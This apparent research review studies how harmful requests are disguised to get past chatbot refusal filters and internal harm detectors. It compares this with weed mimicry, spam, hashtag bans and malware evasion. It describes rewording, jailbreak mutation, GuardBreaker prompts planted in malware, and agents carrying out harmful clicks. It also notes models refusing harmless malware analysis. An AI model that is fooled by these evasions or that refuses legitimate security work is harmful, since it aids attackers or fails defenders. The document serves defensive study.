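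The failure was fairly easy to fix. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests in safety tests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses, but the model no longer acted on them.

Asking a model to check itself may not be enough. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents (models that operate a computer for a user) on tasks where the next click would harm someone. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. When the researchers asked them separately about those cases, the agents said in 81% to 89% of them that the action should stop. Asking at the moment of the click reduced harmful actions by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

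### What a detector inside the model can catch

Zhao and colleagues proposed a filter, Latent Guard, that uses the harm signal, so a disguise that suppressed only the refusal would no longer work. On harmful requests with persuasive wording, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with one model, Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) got less encouraging results from a broader test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They gave 15 models 2,248 reworded requests, about three-quarters of them harmful, and confirmed that the harm signal at the end of the request was largely independent of whether a particular model refused. But when they set each detector to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, Latent Guard typically caught 23% of the harmful ones, compared with 32% for the models'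 own refusals and about 40% for Llama Guard 3.

Moving Latent Guard to the point just before the reply raised its share to 44%. But the signal there mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so it can't serve as an independent check. Mishra and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which accounted for part of the gain. Of 135 sampled replies that this method counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

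When Mishra and colleagues put the same kinds of jailbreak wrapping around harmful and harmless requests, the internal detector Latent Guard did little better than chance at its published setting. Yet an internal detector ought to do best against disguises such as personas, which leave the harm signal high.

Reworded requests are even harder to detect, because rewording lowers the signal that the detector relies on. Karne's three internal detectors each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests that got past Gemma with softer wording. Three of the four separate classifiers missed fewer. Mishra and colleagues tested 750 harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding argument attached. On the three models they examined most closely, between 366 and 568 of these requests got past the model, Latent Guard in both positions, and Llama Guard 3.

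### When the text does not reveal the intent

Some of these misses may be unavoidable. Yuan and colleagues describe the request that o3 answered as "not inherently malicious", because someone with a lawful purpose could have sent it. Suppose 100 people send the same request and one is an attacker. A filter that reads only the request has to block all 100 or none. Checking the model's activations doesn't help, because the same text produces the same activations.

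The dual-use requests in OpenSafeIntent are deliberately of this kind. They contain no hidden intent, so an unsafe answer to one isn't a failure to spot it. The model may still be able to recognise that the answer is dangerous. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what sort of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they hadn't answered that way. Safe-completion training tries to use this by judging the answer instead of the requester's intent.

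Nobody knows how many real disguised requests carry no sign of intent. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, the classifier caught 89% of the harmful indirect requests that Gemma answered and flagged about 1% of the harmless indirect ones. Most of those harmful requests must have contained something that the classifier could use to tell them from the harmless ones. But the harmless requests were rewritten everyday chats, so the classifier may have been recognising dangerous subjects rather than intent.

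A stricter test compares harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. Mishra and colleagues cite one such test by Schwarz. Detectors inside the model scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one only 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

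## Comparing with weeding, spam filters and banned hashtags

Farmers have weeded rice by hand for centuries, email companies have filtered spam since the 1990s, and in 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. In all three cases, the weeds, spam or hashtags came to look different. Any mixture of sorting and adaptation could have caused this. Some of the weeds, spammers or users may also have moved elsewhere, and some of the spammers and users may have given up.

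### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass is among the worst weeds of rice fields. Its common form sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but another form stands upright and has green stems, like rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, explains that Asian farmers traditionally pulled up any plant that stood out, so weeds that resembled rice were more likely to survive and set seed. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

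In 2019 an international team published a study that looked for traces of this process in the weed's genes. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account of the project by one of its scientists, describes how the team planted more than 800 samples from around China in one experimental field, three times each. The team repeated the work a year later with about 250 of the samples. Because the plants shared a field, differences in shape came mostly from their genes and not from local soil or water.

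The team then compared the genomes of rice-like and ordinary populations from the Yangtze River basin. In the rice-like plants, the tillers (side shoots from the base of the grass) grew at a narrower angle, which made the young plants look like rice seedlings. These plants descend from ordinary barnyard grass and diverged from it about 1,000 years ago, passing through a period of low genetic diversity. The parts of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect plant shape, including LAZY1, which controls tiller angle. All 87 are candidates, since a gene may lie in such a region just because it is next to a gene that was selected.

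Genetic evidence can show that selection happened, but not what caused it. The date fits hand weeding. China's population was growing quickly at the time, and a fast-ripening rice had begun to allow two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively. The rice-like form has also never become widespread in the main rice region of the United States, where farmers use machines. Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, speculates that the machines are the reason. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in a crowded paddy, although that wouldn't explain the green stems.

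If weeding made the weeds more upright, it did so by removing the less upright plants every season, not by changing how any individual plant grew. The survivors' seeds grew into plants like themselves, so the change lasted. Longjiang Fan, who led the study, calls the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication" in Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

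Something similar happened much faster in India. Wild rice was a serious weed there, so farmers began to plant a variety with purple leaves and pull up the green plants. Within 20 years so many weeds carried the purple-leaf gene that weeding by colour was no longer reliable, according to Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification*. Wild and cultivated rice interbreed, so the weeds got the gene from the crop rather than from a new mutation, and weeding by colour would then have favoured every weed that had it. Zhou and colleagues mention the case briefly in a review and give no counts, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from weeding rather than continued crossing.

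An invented example shows how quickly weeding could do this. Suppose 1% of the weeds are purple, and farmers remove 90% of the green weeds and 10% of the purple ones each season. The survivors then reseed the field with weeds of their own colour. Over three seasons, the purple share rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. Weeding removes about 89% of the weeds in the first season but only about 20% in the fourth.

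Requests that get past a chatbot's filter don't reproduce the way surviving weeds do. Unless the people who sent them come back or others copy them, the filter sorts each day's requests in the same way and no trend develops.

### Mimicry in the other direction

In the best-known kind of mimicry, Batesian mimicry, the disguise runs the opposite way, with a harmless species imitating a harmful one so that predators leave it alone. In the 1850s the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates collected Amazonian butterflies that looked alike but turned out not to be closely related. He reasoned that some tasted bad and had bright colours that birds learned to avoid, while others were edible and gained protection by having the same colours.

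A disguised harmful request imitates a harmless one, as a weed in a rice field imitates rice. This is the reverse of Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one. Harmless requests that sound dangerous don't fit Batesian mimicry either, because the resemblance gets them refused and doesn't help the people who send them.

Two findings about Batesian mimicry may still carry over, because they concern the animal being fooled. The first is that a poor imitation can be good enough when the species it resembles is common and mistakes about that species do a lot of harm. A bird that often meets poisonous butterflies does well to avoid anything similar. Likewise, a company whose users mostly ask honest questions about chemistry loses a lot by blocking everything that resembles one, so a crude disguise may pass. The second is that a disguise can become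 less useful as more attackers adopt it, because blocking it then turns away fewer honest users for each attack stopped.

The second finding is that a mimic only has to copy the features that the predator checks. Some harmless American snakes have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. In field tests, the proportions of the colours mattered for deceiving predators, but the order of the rings did not. Karne's steering experiment suggested that one classifier reacts mainly to bluntness. An attacker may be able to get past such a filter just by wording a harmful request less bluntly.

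### Spam under changing filters

Unlike a weed, a spammer can notice that a message has failed and write another. Spammers opened their own accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and sent test messages to them until they learned how to beat the filter. Some of Hotmail's new filtering techniques worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their release.

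Spammers replaced letters in suspicious words with character codes, which the reader's email program turned back into letters. In 2003 this trick appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail. Legitimate mail almost never contains such codes, so the trick was easy to detect, and the figure fell to 0% soon after filters began to look for it. Spammers also broke up suspicious words with invisible formatting. This trick had many versions, some of them hard to detect, and it rose from 7% of spam in 2003 to 15% in 2004.

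This is fairly good evidence of adaptation. Spammers used both tricks against the same company's filters over the same two years, so a general change in the spam business would not easily explain why one trick vanished while the other doubled. But the figures don't track individual spammers, and some of those who relied on character codes may have stopped sending spam.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied many more techniques in 2006. They used SpamAssassin, a filter with hundreds of tests that each look for one sign of spam, and tracked how often each test matched messages in a large archive. Irwin and Friedman later repeated the work in *Spam Construction Trends* with 169,274 messages, most of them from 2003 to 2007.

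| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It fell to zero or almost zero ("extinction") | 48% | 51% |
| It continued at a steady level ("co-existence") | 13% | 31% |
| It fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

The two studies agree that about half of the techniques died out, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Pu and Webb had not published their method of classifying the trends, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counted a technique as extinct if it was absent for almost the whole period. Irwin and Friedman also used a different version of SpamAssassin and had less than a tenth as many messages per month. Neither set of percentages shows why a technique disappeared.

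Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, looked for the cause by running 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009. If spammers respond to filters, the tests introduced in each version should match fewer messages once that version is in use. This happened with every version except the newest, which spammers had had little time to react to. The version from January 2007 recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the most of the six, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

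Individual spam techniques varied more. Subject lines in all capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Subject lines containing illegal characters rose from 1% to 5% and declined only after 2008.

A trick's decline after a new release doesn't prove that the release caused it. Developers write tests for whatever is common at the time, and a trick at its peak will tend to decline afterwards even if no spammer reacts to the filter. In one of the study's examples, tricks that hid text with web formatting began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's tests for them came out in June 2004. Guerra and colleagues treat this as evidence that filters drove the tricks out. Other filters may well have done so, but this release can't have started the decline. One trick of this kind was also still growing in Hotmail's data in 2004, so the timing depends on whose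 mail one counts.

The archive does help separate the four effects in one way. It comes from bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam, so it records what spammers sent, not what filters let through. A change in the archive therefore can't come directly from sorting by filters. Either spammers changed their methods, or some left and others with different methods replaced them.

Many spammers did neither. In 2010 the newest filter version was the best match for 60% of spam, and older versions were better for the rest. Every version from 2003 onwards usually caught one group, about a fifth of the spam, which probably named its products in plain words. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old software or still believed the old methods worked.

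Later spam looked more like ordinary mail. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, extended the analysis to 5.1 million messages from the same archive, up to 2013, using a program that groups words into topics. Business news was the most common topic until 2004. By the end, the most common was account information, which included fake notices from social networks with harmful links presented as confirmation links. These notices used mimicry instead of the earlier obfuscation with character codes. But criminals might have adopted them even if nobody had filtered email, because social networks were growing rapidly in those years and the notices also had to fool readers.

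Filters remained useful as spam changed. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, but only a small part of it reached inboxes. This growth gives no evidence that filters deterred spammers, and filters may even have encouraged them to send more copies so that a few would get through. Researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail and found that newer spam was not noticeably harder to catch if the filter had learned from recent examples. Spammers may have been rotating between techniques without making overall progress, much as the simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues did.

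### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags connected with eating disorders and put warnings on others. Some users of these tags encourage each other to starve themselves, and Instagram wanted to make such posts harder to find. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how this community responded. Its members began to use altered spellings that others could still recognise, and the spellings became more complex over time.

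Posts with the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more participation and support. Georgia Tech's summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that these posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Its headline adds that banning words "makes it worse".

The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because people who take the trouble to learn a new spelling may have been the most ill or most committed to begin with. The restriction would then have sorted them from the others without making anyone's illness worse.

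The new spellings look more like adaptation, since users had an obvious reason to avoid tags that no longer worked in searches. But Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* that newcomers drove the trend. They used the most heavily altered tags, and those who did so tended to stay active for longer. Many of them may never have had a search blocked, and could have copied the unusual spellings from other posts and taken them further.

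Stewart and colleagues also note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. An altered tag could therefore become popular as a sign of membership, with or without a filter. The restriction probably started the change but may not explain how far it went.

These posts don't show how many people stopped looking for such material, or moved to another site, when their searches failed. The people for whom the restriction worked best would be missing from the data. Georgia Tech reports that the team instead proposed leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, or suggesting search terms related to recovery. Such an approach gives users less reason to invent new spellings.

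### How far the comparison holds

| | Weeds | Spam | Hashtags | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where new forms come from | Mutation and crossing with the crop | Spammers and their software | Users | People and search programs |
| How successful forms spread | Seeds | Copying by other spammers | Copying by other users | Sharing of jailbreaks |
| How the sender learns of a failure | Not at all | A test message doesn't arrive | A search finds nothing | The chatbot refuses |
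| Who can see the disguise | Any farmer | Anyone who receives spam | Anyone on Instagram | Usually only the company |

Weeds vary at random, and a useful trait spreads only as fast as the plants reproduce. Attackers can plan, so disguised requests may be common before any filter has selected for them. An attacker who gets an answer can also tell nobody, in which case the disguise doesn't spread. Unlike weeds, attackers can also give up, so weeding is a poor guide to how many people a filter would deter.

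Spam is a closer comparison, because spammers plan, run tests and copy each other. But a spammer sends the same message to many people, including researchers who set up addresses to catch spam, and a hashtag only works if strangers can find it. Someone asking a chatbot for harmful instructions doesn't need an audience. The company may hold the only record of the request, and if the disguise worked, that record looks harmless. So companies may be slower to notice a new disguise than email providers were to notice a new kind of spam.

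The spam record suggests that filters will affect some disguises more than others. Obfuscation that honest users never produce, such as a cipher, should decline quickly once filters detect it, as the character codes did. Disguises that are rare or come in many versions should last longer. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote new tests for kinds of spam that had reached about 10% of the total. A disguise that only a few attackers use could likewise be too rare to attract a company's attention, and a few attackers are enough to do serious harm with the most dangerous payloads.

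Old disguises could also return. Each new version of SpamAssassin dropped more than a hundred tests that its developers considered out of date. In 2010, spam that the 2007 version recognised better than its successor did became more common. Guerra and colleagues think that spammers may have noticed the gap, and they suggest combining old and new filters. A company that retrains its classifier only on recent attacks would run the same risk.

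The purple rice shows the risk of relying on signs of trustworthiness. Farmers chose a marker that the crop had and the weeds lacked, but the weeds could acquire it. A claimed profession or purpose is an even weaker marker, because an attacker can add it to a request in seconds.

One possible response is to stop judging by appearance. A herbicide kills a weed whether or not it looks like rice. In an account of the barnyard grass project, the scientist asked whether herbicides are now causing the rice-like form to lose its resemblance, a question nobody had answered at the time. But herbicides favour resistant weeds, so changing what a filter reacts to may only change which trait it selects for.

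Nick Feamster, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made a similar proposal for spam, arguing that filters should look at how messages travel through the internet because spammers can change their wording more easily than their routes. Spammers did change their routes somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that the average number of computers a message passed through grew from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013, possibly because spammers wanted to make its source harder to trace. Changing routes is still harder than changing words, and for refusal filters too, it is useful to ask how difficult each change is for the attacker.

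None of the three cases measures displacement or deterrence. The genome study could not count the weeds that hand weeding eliminated, the spam archive contains nothing from people who gave up spamming, and the Instagram posts contain nothing from people who left. The cases make it likely that some attackers will disguise their requests and that others will copy them, but they give no estimate of how many refused people will do either.

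## Comparing with antivirus software

Antivirus companies have already tried judging programs by what they do instead of how they look. People who write malware (harmful software such as viruses and ransomware) have left clearer evidence of their motives than spammers did. Some paid to test their programs against antivirus products before using them, and one gang leader explained why the gang preferred certain tools.

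### Signatures and packing

The simplest way to detect malware is signature matching. Analysts find a short sequence of bytes that identifies one malicious program, and antivirus software blocks every file that contains that sequence. One signature stops every copy of the program if they all look alike, but analysts may need a new signature for each copy if they all look different. Signature matching therefore selects for malware whose appearance varies, and it gives malware writers a reason to vary it. Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2021), in *Survivalism*, a study of Windows malware, write that such variation made signatures less effective.

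Packing is a common way to vary a program's appearance. It compresses or encrypts the program, which then unpacks itself only when it runs. The file looks different, but the program does the same things. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, received more than 680,000 new files a day. Some were repacked copies of malware it had already received.

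Packing has innocent uses too. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, explain that packers began as a way to save disk space and that software companies use them to protect their products from copying. In three years of data that Aghakhani and colleagues obtained from a security company, 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the harmless software was packed. Packing is therefore only weak evidence that a file is malicious.

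Many antivirus products treated packing as strong evidence that a program was malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs that come with Windows 10 and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where 564 were each flagged by more than ten products. Those programs were like the harmless requests that chatbots refuse because they sound alarming.

Training data can cause this mistake. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on harmless programs from one group of packers and malware from another. The classifier learned to recognise the packers, so it passed malware packed with the first group. Karne's retrained classifier similarly learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm when such wording appeared only in its harmful examples.

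Training on harmless and malicious programs packed with the same packers worked much better, but the classifier still missed 42% of the packed malware from real use. When the researchers encrypted every program completely, the classifier couldn't tell malware from harmless software at all, because the encrypted files contained nothing to distinguish them. The text of some dual-use requests similarly contains no sign of the sender's purpose.

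### Watching programs run

An encrypted program has to decrypt itself before it can do anything. Antivirus companies exploited this with behavioural detection, which looks at a program's actions. One method is to run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour is much harder to change than appearance, because the malware still has to achieve its purpose.

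To test this, they built detectors from files that had appeared by September 2019 and tried them on files from the following year. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The score of a standard classifier that reads files without running them fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. Trident takes a majority vote among such a classifier, a set of rules about behaviour, and a language model that reads the sandbox report. It scored 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year.

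The malware was years old by the time Saul and colleagues built Trident, so nobody had designed it to evade Trident. The test shows that Trident coped better with the changes malware writers were making anyway, but not how long that advantage would last once they knew about it. Judging files by behaviour alone also caused more false alarms. The behavioural rules wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless files, compared with 0.1% for the standard classifier, though the combined vote brought the rate back down.

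Some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it is. Maffia and colleagues ran more than 180,000 programs and found at least one technique for evading this kind of analysis in about 30% of malware from 2016 and more than 40% from 2020. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) describes only a slight increase of 12% over the longer period of ten years, although the techniques changed a great deal.

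One of those techniques became less common, probably for a reason that had little to do with detection. Sandboxes usually run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, so some malware checks for a virtual machine and stops if it detects one. Maffia and colleagues found that these checks had declined. They suggest that this was because companies had moved their own servers onto virtual machines, so malware with these checks would also have stopped on the servers it was meant to infect.

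### Imitating normal activity

Computer security researchers called this kind of disguise "mimicry" long before today's chatbots. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied software that watches a computer for signs of a break-in. One type learns what each program normally does and raises an alarm when the program does something unusual. In a mimicry attack, the intruder carries out harmful actions in a pattern that the detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto traced this idea to earlier work and showed that it was possible by modifying an existing attack so that a real detector didn't notice it.

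They also predicted that if such a detector became popular, attackers would routinely learn to evade it, so its "very success" could lead to its downfall. But a mimicry attack is possible only if something harmful fits within what the detector accepts as normal. A program that handles email does a limited number of things, so its normal behaviour can be defined quite narrowly. People ask a general-purpose chatbot about almost everything, which leaves much more room for mimicry.

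Attackers can also use software that the victim already trusts. Windows includes tools that administrators need for tasks such as changing settings and scheduling jobs. Security researchers call malicious use of these tools "living off the land". Barr-Smith and colleagues collected 31.8 million files and had records of behaviour for about half of them. On average, 9.4% of ordinary malware used the tools, compared with 26.3% of malware linked to state-sponsored groups and 2.1% of harmless programs.

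These shares show why the practice is hard to block. Suppose 20 of 1,000 programs are malicious. Blocking every program that used the tools would stop about 2 of the 20 malicious programs, along with about 20 of the 980 harmless ones.

The difference between state-sponsored and ordinary malware may reflect a greater need for stealth, as Barr-Smith and colleagues believe. But the difference doesn't prove that detection drove attackers to these tools, because malware also uses them for routine jobs such as changing settings, and a minority of malware families account for most of the use. State-sponsored groups may have more of these routine jobs to do.

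Barr-Smith and colleagues also tested ten popular antivirus products against six known techniques of this type. The products caught 4 of the 60 combinations. Nine months after the researchers told the companies about the results, the products caught 25. But when they changed the malicious code and left the use of the trusted tool unchanged, they got past the defences in 19 of those 25 cases. Some companies had evidently learned to recognise the example rather than the technique. Several said that a broader rule would block too many legitimate administrators. Anthropic faced much the same trade-off when it repaired Fable 5 after the Amazon report.

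More recent figures are much higher, but they come from security companies and count incidents instead of files. Bitdefender examined 700,000 incidents and found trusted tools in 84% of the major ones, and in 85% of serious incidents in a second dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bitdefender report finds 84% of major attacks now involve legitimate tools* (2025). Blackpoint Cyber reported in 2026 that attackers had abused legitimate remote-management tools in 30.3% of incidents. *Hackers Don't Need Malware Anymore and That Changes Everything* (2026), an article on the technology news site TechSpective, puts the share of attacks that use no malware at 82%, but cautions that state-sponsored groups still build their own tools.

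One incident can involve many programs, and a single use of a trusted tool is enough for it to count, so the difference between 9% and 84% doesn't establish a rise. If an incident involved 19 programs and each had an independent 9.4% chance of using a trusted tool, about 85% of incidents would include at least one that did, with no change in the malware. Sorting may also raise the figure. Attacks that antivirus software stops early are unlikely to become major incidents, so major incidents will contain a disproportionate number of attacks that were hard to detect.

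The evidence about motive is better. The BlackBasta ransomware gang's leader, known as "gg", said, "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected". The quotation comes from a Hacker News article (2025) promoting a Bitdefender product, but it is direct evidence that at least one gang chose trusted tools to avoid detection.

### Detectors that go out of date

If malware writers keep adapting, a detector that stays the same should catch less over time. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Earlier researchers had often mixed apps from different years in both training and testing, which let a classifier learn from malware newer than the malware it was tested on. Two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 under those conditions, but 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from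 the next two years.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, covered a longer period, with just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. The results for the most accurate one were:

| Period of the test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

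The classifier missed substantially more malware over time, though the miss rate varied widely from year to year, and it flagged fewer harmless apps. Malware that imitated harmless apps would have this effect, but so would malware that had stopped resembling the examples from 2013 and 2014, whether or not anyone was trying to fool a detector.

Haque and colleagues list several causes, including updates to Android and new habits among developers, and consider evasion by malware authors the most important. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) also treats evasion as the main cause, arguing that malware authors make money by avoiding detection and so have a reason to keep innovating. The argument about incentives is good, but the accuracy figures can't separate evasion from the other causes. It is also hard to match a change in malware to a change in detection, because researchers generally don't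 know when a piece of malware was written, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out.

Retraining slows the decline. In the tests by Saul and colleagues, monthly updates raised the standard classifier's detection rate from 93.6% to 95.8%. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

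### Testing malware before release

Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often upload early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, read the results and change the code until no product detects it. This is risky because researchers can search the uploads, as Barr-Smith and colleagues did. Criminals therefore have a reason to pay for a service of their own.

AVCheck was one of the largest such services. American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized it and three related websites on 27 May 2025. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, 2025) describes two services that worked together. Crypting altered malware to make it harder for antivirus software to detect, and the other service tested files against antivirus products.

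These services supplied everything required for selection. Crypting produced variants, the tests showed which ones antivirus products missed, and customers could then release those. An antivirus company might never see the variants that failed the tests.

Criminals had used the seized crypting sites for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* (2025). Crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted. Dutch police called crypting an "essential step in deploying malware", and the FBI linked one of the sites to at least 37 other investigations.

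This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the spam archive, which doesn't track individual spammers. Here developers tested a program, saw that an antivirus product had detected it, and altered the same program. They also paid to do this, which means that detection was a problem for them. Detection almost certainly caused some of the changes in malware.

The size of antivirus software's effect is less clear, because nobody can observe what malware would look like without it. The seizure could provide a partial test. If criminals depended on the service, new malware should have become easier to detect after May 2025, at least until they found a replacement. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor The Record's article compares how easy new malware was to detect before and after the seizure.

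An attacker gets similar feedback from a chatbot every time it visibly refuses, and risks only losing the account. The company can see those attempts, but not the ones someone makes against a downloadable classifier on their own computer. However, a request that gets past one classifier may still be blocked by another.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

Security analysts now use language models to examine suspicious files, and attackers can exploit the models' refusals. In August 2026 the security company ESET described a malicious script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that typically targets transport and energy organisations. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that the script contained an alarming request that had no function in the program. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, believes the attackers wanted an AI model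 to notice the request and stop analysing the rest of the file.

GuardBreaker makes a file look more dangerous so that a model will refuse to read it, which is the reverse of disguising a harmful file as harmless. Both tactics exploit a filter that reacts more to alarming words than to the consequences of answering. Explaining what a piece of malware does, for example, mostly helps the people defending against it.

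Markovic's article gives no figures on whether the trick worked. It plausibly could have, because models sometimes refuse this kind of work unprovoked. When Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 500 reports on malware and 500 on harmless programs, its content filter blocked three of the malware reports and none of the others. Counting refusals as "malicious" raised the share of malware caught from 96.2% to 96.8%. If an automated system did the same, attackers would have little reason to provoke refusals, but an analyst would still have no explanation of what the malware did.

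The idea of setting off a detector on purpose is older than language models. In *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues noted that attackers who knew a network detector's signatures could overload it with harmless traffic designed to match them. Companies usually kept their signatures secret to prevent this. Secrecy would be less useful against GuardBreaker, because anyone can guess some of the subjects a chatbot is likely to refuse.

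### What the defender can see

Malware has to run before it does harm, and it usually runs on the victim's computer, where antivirus software can watch it. If the software misses it, the victim may notice the damage, and analysts can recover the file and add it to the training data. This can take a while. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus products' verdicts on a file stabilize after about a year. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that the most common methods of detecting when a classifier is outdated need correct labels immediately, which limits their use for malware.

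A company that runs a chatbot may never get those labels. Someone who obtains harmful instructions can act on them months later, somewhere the company can't observe. Even if the harm is discovered, there may be no evidence linking it to a particular conversation. The company can check each answer before sending it, which is the closest equivalent to running a file in a sandbox, but this check doesn't show what the person will do with the answer.

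The comparison is closer when a model acts as an agent and carries out the task itself. If an attacker uses an agent to break into a network, the company can watch the commands it runs, as antivirus software watches a program. Those commands may still look like an honest administrator's, a problem antivirus companies also have with trusted tools.

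## Looking for disguise in records of real use

AI companies rarely publish records of what people ask their chatbots, so outside researchers have used jailbreaks that people shared online, public collections of conversations, and chat logs that hackers exposed by mistake. The companies also describe some of the misuse they catch. Each source leaves out different people, so each can show only some of the four effects.

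### Jailbreaks that people shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, followed the spread of jailbreaks during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. At least 803 accounts had posted jailbreaks, and 632 of these had posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, averaging about nine each.

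Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Discord and Reddit, but from September about three-quarters came from websites that collect prompts for others to use. Two of the conditions for selection, variation and copying, were therefore present.

These jailbreaks did not look like ordinary requests. They were 50% longer than other prompts on average, and they often combined several methods, such as a fictional setting and a claim to special privileges. Many were written to work with any harmful request, so their writers couldn't make them look like everyday work in chemistry or network security. A collection of shared jailbreaks is therefore a poor place to look for disguises tailored to a single request.

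In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which about 71% of the jailbreaks in the collection worked less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues then slightly reworded the most effective ones. The success rate rose from 48% with the original wording to 52% with 1% of the words changed, 78% with 5% and 86% with 10%. OpenAI's new safeguard seems to have detected the known texts better than the methods behind them, as some antivirus products did when Barr-Smith and colleagues altered their examples.

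The researchers made these changes themselves, so the experiment shows that adapting would have helped attackers, but not that they did adapt. Before the November release, they may have had little reason to, because they could copy old jailbreaks that still worked. Five of the jailbreaks had worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

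A posted jailbreak also comes without a record of how it was written or used. Its writer may have been refused many times, or may have written it for fun and never used it for anything harmful.

### A detector that went out of date

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used part of the same collection to test how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They relabelled that part by hand because they considered the original labels inaccurate, and added jailbreaks from another archive. The resulting set had 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

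Piet and colleagues built this detector after the jailbreaks had changed, so the jailbreaks must have changed for some other reason, even though the change looks like attackers learning to evade a detector. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't tailor their jailbreaks to it.

One possible reason is that people could see ChatGPT's refusals and respond to them. Part of the data comes from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues sampled jailbreaks at random, with probability proportional to their net votes. If users withdrew their votes from jailbreaks that ChatGPT had begun to refuse, the sample would shift towards those that still worked. That would be selection by a refusal filter, though not by the detector in the study.

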